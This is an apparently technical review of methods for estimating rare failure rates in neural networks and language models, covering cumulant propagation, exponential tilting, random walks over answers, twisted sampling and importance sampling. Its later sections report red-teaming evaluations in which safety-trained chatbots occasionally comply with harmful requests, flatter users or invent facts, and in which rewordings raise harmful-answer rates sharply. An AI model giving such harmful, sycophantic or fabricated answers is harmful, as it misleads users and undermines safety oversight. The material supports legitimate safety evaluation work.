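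*Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (Wang, Katsevich and Tong, 2026) avoids the search for many points by using the curvature of the failure boundary at the single most likely failure. It proves an explicit error bound that grows only as a modest power of the number of input variables, whereas earlier guarantees for normal proposals held for a fixed number of variables as p shrank to zero. The proof assumes that the boundary is smooth and that one point accounts for most of the failures. The telescope classifier had a boundary made of flat pieces and 217 points instead of one.

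### How cumulant propagation works

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) take the second approach, which doesn't involve looking for failures. (This is Wilson Wu of the Alignment Research Center, not the Wu of Wu and Hilton.) *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* aims to compute the average output of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) when the inputs are standard normal. MLPs are networks that alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying an activation function, such as ReLU, to each number separately.

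The method tracks the joint cumulants of the neurons in each layer. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' means, and the second-order cumulants are the covariances of all pairs. The third-order cumulants have an entry for every triple of neurons and measure how lopsided the neurons' joint distribution is. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, 65,536 covariances and 16.8 million third-order entries, many of them duplicates. The user picks the highest order q to track.

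A linear layer adds no error of its own. If its weights form a matrix W, the means μ become Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. A third-order cumulant gets one factor of W for each of its three neurons, and higher orders follow the same pattern.

The activation function requires an approximation. With q = 2, the method treats its inputs as jointly normal. A one-dimensional integral then gives the exact mean and variance of each neuron's output, which are 0.399 and 0.341 for a ReLU with a standard normal input. To estimate the covariance between two neurons' outputs, the method multiplies the covariance of their inputs by the average slope of the activation function at each neuron. For ReLUs with standard normal inputs, the average slope is ½, so the estimated output covariance is a quarter of the input covariance. If the inputs have a correlation of 1/16, a typical size at width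 256, the estimate is 0.0156 and the exact value is 0.0159.

Applying the same shortcut to a neuron's own variance would give 0.25 instead of 0.341, and widening the network would not reduce that error. Wu and colleagues therefore handle repeated neurons separately, and for odd q they also track one summary number of the next order. When they removed these two adjustments, the method no longer performed as well as sampling. For higher orders, a longer formula combines products of cumulants with averages of the activation function's higher derivatives.

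The approximation is good because the weights are random and the layers are wide. Each neuron's input is a sum of many activations multiplied by unrelated weights, so by the central limit theorem it is nearly normal, and its higher cumulants shrink as the width grows.

### Cost and accuracy

Let d be the width and ε² the mean squared error that the user will accept. Direct sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of the network, each costing about d² operations, for a total of d²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that cumulant propagation can reach the same error in about d/ε² operations, a factor of d fewer. The theorem has several conditions:

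- The weights are independent normal variables with variance 2/d, and the error is an average over such networks.
- The number of layers stays fixed as the width grows.
- The activation functions are polynomials, which excludes ReLU, although Wu and colleagues expect the result to extend to general activation functions.
- ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/d², but no faster than some power of 1/d.

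For larger errors, they prove only that the method matches sampling. The reduction in work depends on storing the highest-order cumulants compactly, and at practical widths it is smaller than the theorem suggests. For third-order cumulants in a network with four hidden layers of width 256, they count about 57 billion operations without compact storage and 11 billion with it, a factor of five instead of 256.

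The experiments used ReLU networks of width 256 and took their reference values from 17 billion samples per network. With two hidden layers, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling for the same number of operations. With four layers, their error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. The best versions also often took longer to run than sampling, because the code was not optimised.

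The methods' main weakness on random networks is depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows like (L/d)^q, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree. Sampling does not have this problem. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that the methods "break down as the depth grows" and invites others to improve them. The contest's first phase used networks with 32 layers, according to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey by a participant.

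### A test on rare events

Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with one that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output became a small probability. They tested 205 random networks of width 256, with three ReLU layers before the threshold, and grouped the results by the true probability. They tracked third-order cumulants in cumulant propagation and gave direct sampling a similar amount of computing, enough for 5,695 draws.

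With that many draws, direct sampling becomes useless below a probability of about 1/5,695, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. At probabilities around 2 × 10⁻⁶, cumulant propagation still had a relative error below 30%, while the formula for direct sampling gives about 1,000%. Cumulant propagation had a lower error than every alternative down to nearly 2 × 10⁻⁸. At smaller probabilities, no method did much better than always answering zero. The comparison uses squared error, which hardly penalises severe underestimates, so having the lowest error at the smallest probabilities doesn't mean that the estimates had the right order of magnitude.

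One alternative estimated the final neuron's mean and variance from samples, then computed the probability from a normal distribution. It did about as well as using a propagated mean and variance, so most of its error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. Another alternative also estimated the third cumulant from samples, which improved the results, but propagating that cumulant through the network gave a more accurate value.

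At the threshold, the main correction to the normal curve is the third-cumulant term of an Edgeworth series:

p ≈ 1 − Φ(t) + κ₃(t² − 1)φ(t)/(6σ³),

where t is the distance from the neuron's mean to the threshold in standard deviations, and σ is the standard deviation. For the sum of ten exponential variables at a = 30, this formula gives 3.5 × 10⁻⁹, about 2,000 times too low. It works better in wide random networks because their neurons are much closer to normal.

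### Why a few cumulants do not determine a tail

One could instead put the propagated cumulants into the series for K and use the saddlepoint formula. For the toy sum, the first four cumulants are 10, 10, 20 and 60. Cutting the series off at different points and applying the Lugannani–Rice formula at a = 30 gives:

| Terms kept | Solutions of K'(θ) = 30 | Estimate of p | Exact ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
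| 2 | 2 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 56,000 |
| 3 | 1 and −2 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 12 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 |
| All | 2/3 | 7.13 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 |

Each extra term helps here, but the Chernoff bound is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on p. With two terms, it is 2 × 10⁻⁹, far below p. The cubic also has a second solution, θ = −2, where K'' is −30. This is impossible for a real distribution, because K'' should be the variance of the tilted score and a variance cannot be negative.

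For other scores, the equation can have no positive solution. For example, the number of heads in ten tosses of a fair coin has cumulants 5, 2.5, 0 and −1.25. The slope of the four-term K rises to 8.33 at θ = 2 and then falls, so the equation has two positive solutions for a threshold of 8 heads and none for 9, although 9 or more heads come up about 1% of the time.

These problems have a common cause. By Marcinkiewicz's theorem, if K is a polynomial, its degree is at most two, so a series cut off after a nonzero third or fourth term is not the K of any distribution. To prove this for these cases, note that K must be convex. With three terms, K'' is a sloping straight line, so it is negative for some θ. With four terms and a negative fourth cumulant, K'' is negative for large θ. If the fourth cumulant is positive, K may be convex, but exp(K(it)) should also equal the average of exp(itS), whose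 absolute value can't exceed 1. For the toy sum cut off after four terms, the absolute value of exp(K(it)) at t = 2 is e²⁰.

Even with exact cumulants, an estimate can miss the failures that matter. In the chatbot with two modes, one conversation in a million has a mean harm score of 8 instead of 0. This adds about 0.0005 to the third cumulant and 0.004 to the fourth, both of which would otherwise be zero. At a threshold of 6, correcting the normal curve for these two cumulants raises the estimate from 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, but the true rate is still about 800 times higher. The rare mode contributes much more to the high-order cumulants, but the number of joint cumulants grows by a factor of the network's width with each order.

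### From random networks to language models

Training could put such a rare mode into a network. According to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, specific higher-order deviations from a normal distribution can become much more important in a trained network. The "advice" that the Center hopes to record during training would have to specify which of these deviations the algorithm should track. One proposal is to describe the trained weights as random draws from a more structured distribution, but according to the post, this doesn't quite work as stated.

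There is some evidence from trained networks, all at small scale. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16 by minimising a propagated estimate of the error. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They also cite Fischer and colleagues, who had used means and covariances to train small classifiers of handwritten digits. Understanding a trained network well enough to say which structure matters is harder. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the largest network the Alignment Research Center believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and that a serious attempt on one with 432 failed.

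It is also unclear how far calculation can beat sampling. The Center conjectures that a method based on a computation's structure can always at least match sampling. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) examined the stronger claim that such a method can always beat sampling by a logarithmic factor. They found methods that do so for several problems, including estimating the fraction of inputs that satisfy a random logic formula. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the stronger claim, but the original conjecture remains open.

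A deployed language model also differs from these test cases in its inputs. They are text, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of the prompts people write. Wu and colleagues list handling input distributions known only through examples as an open problem. Fitting a normal distribution to the model's activations would introduce the same kind of bias as in Parulekar and Liu's splitting method.

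Attention layers are a further obstacle. They let a language model combine information from different tokens by multiplying activations by one another. The linear constraints in the integer program can't represent such products exactly, and the propagation formulas above cover only activation functions that act on one neuron at a time. The model also feeds each sampled token back in as input, so calculating the failure rate of a 500-token answer means following the distribution through 500 dependent runs of the network, when eight layers were already enough to cause difficulty.

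Finally, both methods need failure to be defined mathematically in terms of the network's output, such as the output exceeding 3, and harm has no such definition. A developer could attach a judge network to the end of the model and treat the two as one larger network, but the judge is also a deep, trained network, and its false alarms would count as failures.

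## Can a language model be sampled under an exponential tilt?

Sampling answers to a fixed prompt requires only a score for each finished answer, unlike the calculations from a network's weights. If we could draw answers from the tilted distribution, the estimators described earlier would apply to a chatbot without change. This is difficult because a language model generates one token at a time, while the tilt depends on the whole answer.

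### Why tilting one token at a time fails

Let y = y₁…y_m be an answer of m tokens. Its probability P(y) is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and the tilted distribution over whole answers is

P_θ(y) = P(y) exp(θS(y) − K(θ)).

To draw from P_θ from left to right, we need the tilted probability of each next token. Define the future value of an unfinished answer as

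V(y₁…y_t) = E[exp(θS) | y₁…y_t],

where the average runs over all the ways the model might ordinarily continue. Adding up the tilted probabilities of all answers that share a beginning gives

P_θ(y_t | y₁…y_{t−1}) = P(y_t | y₁…y_{t−1}) × V(y₁…y_t) / V(y₁…y_{t−1}).

The correct tilt therefore multiplies each token's probability by the factor by which that token changes the future value V. Before the first token, V is exp(K(θ)). Computing V exactly requires summing over every possible continuation, so the same circularity arises as with yes-or-no verdicts. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) calls such a distribution "non-causal", because the probability of an early token depends on text that comes after it.

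A small example shows what happens without the future value. Suppose a chatbot starts its answer with "Sorry" 99% of the time and with "Sure" 1% of the time. Answers that start with "Sorry" always score 0. Those that start with "Sure" score 1 (harmful) a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, so p is 0.001. With e^θ = 1,000, the future value is 1 after "Sorry" and 0.9 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9 after "Sure". The true tilt raises the share of "Sure" from 1% to 50.5%, and half of all tilted answers are harmful. If we tilt each token by the score so far, the probabilities of the opening words don't change, because the score is still 0 after either word. Only 1% of answers then start with "Sure", and about 1% of all answers are harmful.

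The sum of independent exponential variables avoided this problem because the later terms do not depend on those already drawn. The later terms therefore contribute the same factor whatever value is drawn next, and that factor cancels.

### The link to reward training

Developers already train language models towards a tilted distribution. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they adjust a model Q to earn a high reward while a penalty keeps it close to the original model P. With S as the reward and β as the weight of the penalty, training maximises

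E_Q[S] − β KL(Q‖P),

where KL(Q‖P) is the KL divergence of Q from P. Set θ = 1/β and multiply by θ. Since θS = K(θ) + log(P_θ/P), the objective becomes

θE_Q[S] − KL(Q‖P) = K(θ) − KL(Q‖P_θ).

A divergence is never negative, so the maximum is K(θ), and only Q = P_θ reaches it. A penalty weight of 0.1, for example, corresponds to a tilt of 10. A perfectly trained model would generate independent draws from the tilted distribution with the same compute as ordinary text generation.

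Real training doesn't reach this optimum. It improves the model using the model's own samples, so it can't reinforce a kind of answer that never appears in them. The objective also barely penalises omissions. If Q leaves out a tenth of the tilted distribution and reproduces the rest in the right proportions, the objective falls by only −log 0.9 ≈ 0.11, even if the missing tenth contains an entire kind of failure. Zhao and colleagues call this mode-dropping and associate it with standard reinforcement learning methods. Dorman and colleagues add that most such methods aren't guaranteed to find the global optimum.

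A trained model is still useful as a proposal, because the developer can compute its importance weights from the token probabilities of the two models without knowing K. The value of the training objective is a poor substitute for K because it is lower than K unless training is perfect, so using it in the tilted estimator would underestimate the failure rate.

The relation also works in reverse. If safety training on a harmlessness reward R reached its optimum, tilting the trained model on −R with θ = 1/β would recover the model from before that training. The earlier model could therefore serve as a ready-made proposal, although it would under-represent any failure that safety training made more common.

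### Cutting and regenerating answers

Dorman and colleagues don't train a model. They use transition path sampling, a method from statistical physics that takes a random walk over whole answers. It belongs to the same Metropolis–Hastings family as the walk that Wu and Hilton used on inputs. Starting from an ordinary answer y, each step is as follows:

1. Pick a position in the answer at random, keep the tokens up to it and delete the rest.
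2. Let the model write a new ending in the ordinary way, and score the resulting answer y′.
3. If y′ scores at least as high as y, move to y′.
4. If y′ scores lower, move to it with probability exp(θ(S(y′) − S(y))). Otherwise stay at y and count it again.

After enough steps, the walk visits answers in proportion to their tilted probabilities. The Metropolis–Hastings rule compares the tilted probability of y′, multiplied by the chance of proposing the step back to y, with the same product for y and the step forward. Both answers have the same beginning, and the model itself writes both endings, so its probabilities cancel. K(θ) cancels too, which leaves only the change in score. (If the answers differ in length, the rule also includes the ratio of their lengths.)

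Dorman and colleagues illustrate the rule in their conference slides with the prompt "The sky is" and the readability index described earlier. The walk moves from "blue and cloudy. What day is it?", which scores −3.86, to "blue, radiant and dazzling", which scores 2.26. The next proposal replaces "dazzling" with "cloudy" and scores 0.91. The acceptance probability is 0.87, which corresponds to a tilt of about 0.1. The random number drawn is 0.94, which is above 0.87, so the proposal is rejected and the walk stays where it is.

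The paper and slides use the opposite sign for the tilt. They weight answers by exp(−λS), so λ = −θ, and a negative λ favours high scores.

The method needs only the model's completions, not its weights or token probabilities. Dorman and colleagues therefore suggest that outside researchers could apply it to commercial models, although the service would have to let them supply the beginning of the model's answer.

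### Reaching K in small steps

The walk produces tilted answers, but their importance weights still require K(θ). As shown earlier, estimating K from ordinary draws costs about as much as counting failures. Intermediate tilts avoid that cost. The slope of K at any tilt t is the mean score under that tilt, and K(0) = 0, so

K(θ) = ∫ E_t[S] dt, with t running from 0 to θ.

This identity replaces the average of exp(θS), which depends on extremely rare draws, with ordinary averages of the score at several tilts. For the sum of ten exponential variables, five equally spaced tilts give these means:

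| Tilt t | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the tilted sum | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 30 |

Simpson's rule, a standard formula for approximating an integral from a few points, gives

K(2/3) ≈ (10 + 4 × 12 + 2 × 15 + 4 × 20 + 30)/18 = 11.00.

The exact value is 10.99, so exp(K) is 1.4% too high. In practice the means are estimated from samples, and with 330 independent draws at each tilt (1,650 in total), the random error in exp(K) is about 10%. Estimating K from ordinary sums to similar accuracy would take about two billion draws.

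Smaller jumps need fewer draws because, by the earlier rule, reweighting takes roughly exp(D) draws, where D is the KL divergence between the two distributions. For neighbouring tilts, D is about half of K'' times the square of the gap, so halving the gap cuts D to about a quarter. In the toy example, D is 9.0 for the single jump from 0 to 2/3, which takes about 8,200 draws. The four smaller jumps have divergences of 0.18, 0.27, 0.46 and 0.95, and the largest takes about three draws. For a sum of m terms, every jump stays this small if the number of stages grows like √m, whereas the number of draws needed for a single jump grows exponentially with m.

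All of this assumes we can sample from each intermediate tilt. Dorman and colleagues raise the tilt gradually within each random walk, a technique physicists call annealing. Each stage starts from the last answer of the previous stage, which is already fairly typical of the new tilt.

### Combining the stages

To recover K, Dorman and colleagues use the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR), a method from computational chemistry that pools the draws from all stages. Let stage k have tilt θ_k and N_k draws, and number the pooled draws by i, with scores Sᵢ. For every draw, compute

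Mᵢ = Σ N_k exp(θ_k Sᵢ − K(θ_k)), summed over the stages k.

This is the number of times the whole experiment should produce that answer, divided by the answer's ordinary probability. The values of K must then satisfy one equation for each stage j:

exp(K(θ_j)) = Σ exp(θ_j Sᵢ)/Mᵢ, summed over all draws i.

The unknown values appear on both sides, because each Mᵢ contains them. A computer can start from a guess, calculate the right-hand side, use the results as the next guess and repeat until the values stop changing. The condition K(0) = 0 fixes the one constant that the equations leave undetermined. The failure rate is then

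p̂ = Σ 1/Mᵢ, summed over the failing draws.

With one stage at zero tilt, Mᵢ is the number of draws and the formula reduces to counting failures. With one stage at tilt θ, it reduces to the tilted estimator. With several stages, it is importance sampling from a mixture, and each draw's weight must depend on all the tilts, as the earlier two-sided example showed.

The equations give reliable values only if neighbouring stages overlap, meaning that some scores are reasonably common in both. Dorman and colleagues estimated the probability that a draw from one stage could have come from another, and their stages met the required minimum of 0.03 for neighbours. They warn that if the score distribution changes abruptly at some tilt, the stages there would need to be closer together.

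### Results on a model that writes children's stories

Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. In the main experiment, the model continued one unfinished sentence about a rhinoceros for 100 tokens at temperature 1. They used two scores, the readability index (capped at 15) and the logarithm of the completion's probability under the model.

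For each score, they ran ten walks towards high values and ten towards low ones. Each walk went through ten tilts and took 40,000 steps at each tilt. This produced about 8 million completions and took about 400 million tokens, because a step rewrites only half of the text on average. They added 200,000 ordinary completions and compared the result with 4.2 million completions sampled directly, which took about 420 million tokens.

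The direct histogram had many empty bins in the tails. The tilted histogram had completions throughout and much narrower confidence intervals, and it extended to readability scores well beyond those in the training stories. Dorman and colleagues estimate that the rarest properties they sampled occur in a completion with probability 10⁻¹⁴.

In their slides, Dorman and colleagues describe this as an improvement of 10⁸ over direct sampling. They appear to have divided 10¹⁴, the number of ordinary completions expected to contain one such event, by about 10⁶ samples. With the 8 million completions actually generated, the ratio would be closer to 10⁷. Both ratios measure how far into the tail the method reached, not how much faster it achieved a given accuracy. Nobody has an independent value for a probability of 10⁻¹⁴ in this model, so the method's accuracy there is unknown.

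### How well the walks converged

Dorman and colleagues discarded the first tenth of each walk's steps at every tilt, when the walk might still have been adjusting. They also dropped any tilt at which the walks disagreed too much, meaning a Gelman–Rubin statistic of 1.1 or more. This statistic compares the variation between walks with the variation within them and approaches 1 as they converge. About 7 million completions remained.

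Dorman and colleagues then compared the final estimates with those from only the first half of the steps at each tilt. Most bins changed little, but some in the tails changed by nearly as much as their final height. They conclude that the tail estimates may still change substantially but are probably of the right order of magnitude. That may be too generous for the worst bins, where the shorter run could have given either about twice the final value or almost nothing. They also found that longer walks would probably reduce the error more than additional walks, which would have the same bias if they were the same length.

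The method also needs adjusting from prompt to prompt. On four other prompts with the same tilts, it nearly always reached further into the tails than direct sampling, but it did worse in the lower tail for one prompt.

Many of the sampled completions with the highest readability scores were repetitive nonsense rather than difficult prose. One repeats the syllable "ru" more than fifty times without a space, which the index counts as one very long word. The model gave many of these texts a high probability, so they are real features of its output, but a developer looking for difficult writing would have measured the wrong thing. Tilting on a flawed harm score could likewise favor text that scores high without being harmful.

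Neither score measures harm, and the slides list a safety measure on a larger model as future work. Computation may not be the main obstacle. The two histograms required about a billion tokens, and Dorman and colleagues calculate that Google's systems processed that many in about a second in 2025. But a safety test would require repeating the work for each prompt and having a judge score every proposed answer.

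### A test against known probabilities

Yang and colleagues ran the same sampler on events whose probabilities they could check. They gave GPT-2 Small a short prompt and estimated how often a particular token appears among the next ten. The score was the token's average log-probability across those ten positions. Ten walks went through tilts from 0.1 to 1, and each estimate used 128,000 completions, including some ordinary draws.

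| Target token | True rate | Rate among sampled completions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| atten | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| iminary | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 |
| sembly | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0 |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the zeros to the walk's local edits, which make it difficult to reach isolated kinds of answer. They note that walks can miss an event completely and still pass the Gelman–Rubin check. But the tilts may also have been too weak. The sampler made the two tokens that did appear only about two and six times as common as in ordinary text. At six times its natural rate, the third token would have appeared only once or twice in 128,000 completions. Yang and colleagues used the same tilts for every token without tuning them, so the experiment shows that the method can fail silently,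 but not how well a tuned version would do.

### Where the walk gets stuck

The walk works best when an answer can become worse gradually. For example, a story can gain one long word, keep it and then gain another. The walk works much less well when the opening words determine the score. In an answer of 100 tokens, only about one cut in a hundred is early enough to change the opening. Such a cut also deletes everything that gave the answer its high score, so the walk usually rejects the replacement.

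In the earlier example, a chatbot has a rare mode that occurs in one conversation in a million. Suppose the first word of a 100-token answer selects the mode. A walk in the ordinary mode enters the rare mode only if a step replaces the first word, which happens in about one step in 100, and the new word selects the rare mode, which has a probability of one in a million. This takes about 100 million steps on average. Ten walks, each with 40,000 steps at each of ten tilts, take 4 million steps in total and have about a 4% chance of entering the mode even once. Direct sampling would be better, because 4 million ordinary answers would contain about four from the rare mode.

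The checks would not reveal the problem, because all ten walks would explore the same ordinary mode and agree. The integral identity would then give the K of that mode alone. At a tilt of 3, K would come out as 4.5 instead of 14.7, making exp(K) too low by a factor of about 26,000.

The published algorithm also requires every cut to keep at least the first token. This hardly mattered for the rhinoceros story, because the prompt stopped in the middle of the word "rhinoceros" and the first token only had to complete it. But if a chatbot's first word determines whether it refuses, no walk could ever switch between refusing and complying. Allowing cuts before the first token would fix this, but walks would still move slowly between modes.

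Dorman and colleagues suggest several improvements that they did not test:

- **Infilling.** A model that can rewrite the middle of a text would change early words without discarding the ending.
- **Parallel tempering.** Walks at different tilts run side by side and sometimes swap answers, so a strongly tilted walk can escape from an answer on which it is stuck.
- **A different writer.** A jailbreak prompt or a fine-tuned model proposes the new endings, and the acceptance rule corrects for the difference.

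Parallel tempering would spread a rare kind of failure to other walks once one walk had found it, but it wouldn't make that failure much easier to find in the first place. A different writer could make it easier to find if it produces that kind of failure more often.

The score must also vary among harmless answers. With a yes-or-no verdict, the walk accepts every change from one harmless answer to another, so it is no better than ordinary sampling until it finds a failure by chance. Longer answers require more computation per step, because each step rewrites half of the text on average, and they make changes to the opening even rarer.

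### Learning the future value

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo returns to generating answers from left to right. Zhao and colleagues train a function, called a twist, to approximate the future value V of an unfinished answer. Write ψ_t for the twist after t tokens, with ψ₀ = 1. The method generates many answers in parallel and repeats these steps for each token:

1. Extend every unfinished answer by one token from a proposal q, which may be the original model or one that also favours tokens with a high twist.
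2. Give each answer the weight (P/q) × (ψ_t/ψ_{t−1}), where P and q are the probabilities of the new token.
3. Redraw the answers in proportion to their weights, so that promising ones multiply and others disappear.

At the last token, the true value of exp(θS) replaces the twist. The product of the average weights from all steps is an unbiased estimate of exp(K(θ)). Using the judge's verdict C in place of exp(θS) gives an unbiased estimate of p directly.

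Poor twists make the estimate less accurate but don't bias it, because each twist appears once in a numerator and once in the next denominator and so cancels. In the example with "Sorry" and "Sure", the correct twist after "Sure" is 100.9, and a proposal based on it starts half of its answers with that word. If training produced a twist of 10 instead, 9% of answers would start with "Sure", and the estimate would need more samples to be as accurate. With perfect twists and the matching proposal, all answers have the same weight at every step and the estimate has no random error.

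Learning good twists for rare yes-or-no failures is hard because it requires examples of those failures. Yang and colleagues tried a version without learning, which scored each unfinished answer by generating 20 two-token continuations. For ten tokens with rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, it was on average 0.87 times as efficient as direct sampling. Repeated redrawing had filled the sample with copies of a few high-scoring beginnings.

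Liu and colleagues cite two successors that keep the learned twists, a self-distilled version by Kim and others (2025) and an adaptive multilevel version from their own group (2026), which is designed for rare events. Their weighted ensemble method uses no twists and draws every token from the original model. At checkpoints, it sorts the unfinished answers into groups that seem to have similar prospects. It then copies or removes answers until each group has about the same number, and divides each group's total probability equally among its answers. The final estimate is the total probability carried by the failing answers. This estimate is unbiased however the groups are formed, and the same answers can be reused if the developer later changes the definition of harm.

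Weighted ensemble draws only from the original model, so it can copy only beginnings that some draw has already produced. If failures start with a word that has a probability of one in a million, the method can't reach a failure until that word is drawn. A proposal based on a twist scores every token in the vocabulary and could choose the word immediately, but only if the twist had already learned in training that the word leads to failure.

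## How accurate are approximate tilts on harmful outputs?

Drawing from the exact tilted distribution of a chatbot's answers is hard, but importance sampling works with any proposal whose probabilities we can compute. A practical choice is a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. The copy, Q, also writes one token at a time, so the importance weight of an answer with m tokens is a product of m ratios:

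w(y) = P(y)/Q(y) = Π P(y_t | y₁…y_{t−1}) / Q(y_t | y₁…y_{t−1}).

Both models compute these token probabilities as they run, so the weight is exact and K is not needed.

A modified copy is only an approximate tilt, because it may make some failures much more common and others hardly more common at all. Yang and colleagues separate the two ways in which a proposal can be inefficient:

relative variance per draw = (1 − r)/r + χ²/r,

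where r is the share of the copy's answers that fail. The term χ² measures how unevenly the copy amplifies different failures, and it is zero if every failure becomes more common by the same factor. For the sum of ten exponential variables at the saddlepoint, r is 0.46, so the first part is 1.2 and the second is 6.7. Once half of the draws fail, the first part is at most 1, and any large remaining variance must come from uneven weights.

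Weights are more likely to be uneven for long answers. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. The log-weight of an m-token answer then has variance 0.04m. If it is roughly normal, the unevenness multiplies the number of draws needed by exp(0.04m), which is about 55 for 100 tokens and 490 million for 500 tokens. A useful copy therefore has to stay close to the original model on most tokens.

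### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues first checked whether models with safety training give rare harmful answers. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks, and sampled 10,000 answers to each from five models at temperature 1. An answer counted as harmful if the benchmark's judge scored it at least 0.75 out of 1. The table compares these results with those from one answer per request at temperature 0.

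| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models can depend on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but on more after about 1,000 samples each.

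The last column is very sensitive to the judge's false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even for a model that never failed.

### Choosing the modified copy

Angell and colleagues build proposals by altering the model's internal activations as it generates text. They can adjust the strength of the alteration, how much of the original model's token probabilities to mix back in at every step, and the number of tokens after which the original model takes over.

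Letting the original model write the later tokens helps because those tokens then have a ratio of 1 and add nothing to the variance. In the earlier example, a chatbot starts with "Sure" 1% of the time and then gives a harmful answer in a tenth of those cases. If a proposal starts with "Sure" half of the time and lets the original model write the rest, every failure has a weight of 0.02 and the relative variance is 19, compared with 999 for direct sampling. Getting the error down to 10% then takes 1,900 draws instead of about 100,000.

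Mixing in the original model at every token protects less against large weights than the defensive mixture described earlier, which capped every weight at 10. If the original model has a mixture weight of one tenth at each token, each token's probability ratio is at most 10, but an answer's weight is the product of these ratios, so the weight of a 100-token answer could in principle reach 10¹⁰⁰.

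The choice among settings uses the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for finding importance sampling proposals. It looks for the proposal with the smallest KL divergence of the real failures from it. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, this divergence is also roughly the logarithm of the number of draws needed. Minimising it is the same as maximising the average of log Q(y) over real failures, which are too rare to collect directly. Angell and colleagues therefore proceed as follows:

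1. Draw answers using many randomly chosen settings, and compute each answer's importance weight wᵢ.
2. For each candidate setting, compute −(1/n) Σ wᵢCᵢ log Q(yᵢ).
3. Keep the setting with the lowest value.

Step 2 only recomputes token probabilities for existing answers, so testing another candidate needs no new samples. For the toy sum, the same criterion gives a tilt with mean 31.4, the average of the real failing sums, instead of 30. θ is then 0.68 instead of 0.67, and the variance is practically the same.

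Angell and colleagues ran the search on 10% of the requests, then used one setting per model for all the requests. With 500 draws per request, the chosen setting had a lower mean squared error than the alternatives they compared, for every model. However, the criterion can only account for failures that turned up in step 1. If no setting produces a particular kind of failure, the search does not penalize settings for missing it.

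### What the comparison with direct sampling can confirm

With 1,000 draws per request, most of the importance sampling estimates were close to those from 10,000 direct draws. Angell and colleagues say that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 are enough for probabilities of the order of 10⁻⁴. These counts exclude the draws used to choose the proposal, which all the requests share.

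Importance sampling gave similar savings on harmless but leading questions, including 20 that could prompt excessive agreement with the user and 20 that could prompt invented facts. On two models, it was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest for the rarer behaviour.

The direct estimates are a weak reference for the smallest failure probabilities. At p = 10⁻³, 10,000 draws contain about ten failures. Angell and colleagues note that the 95% interval starts at 4.8 × 10⁻⁴. Its upper end is 1.8 × 10⁻³, though their footnote misprints the exponent. At p = 10⁻⁴, 10,000 draws contain one failure on average and none 37% of the time.

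The main plots also leave out requests whose reference estimate is zero. A request with a true rate of 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, its reference estimate is at least ten times too high. The comparison therefore gives good evidence for rates above about 10⁻³, some evidence around 10⁻⁴ and almost none below that.

Yet some reported rates are far smaller. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 is 5.0 × 10⁻¹², a rate at which direct sampling would need 200 billion answers to expect one failure. If the estimate comes from 1,000 draws, the weights of all the harmful answers among them add up to only 5 × 10⁻⁹. The original model would almost never write those answers, but it might fail in some other way that the copy rarely produces, which would cause the silent underestimation described earlier. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same request is exactly zero.

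### Small changes in wording

Angell and colleagues then asked Grok-3, another language model, to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. The failure rate often changed by several orders of magnitude. These are the results for two requests, comparing the original wording with the rewording that had the highest estimate:

| Model | First request | Second request |
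|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² → 0.0015 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ → 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ → 0.0014 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ → 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 → 0.14 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ → 0.45 |

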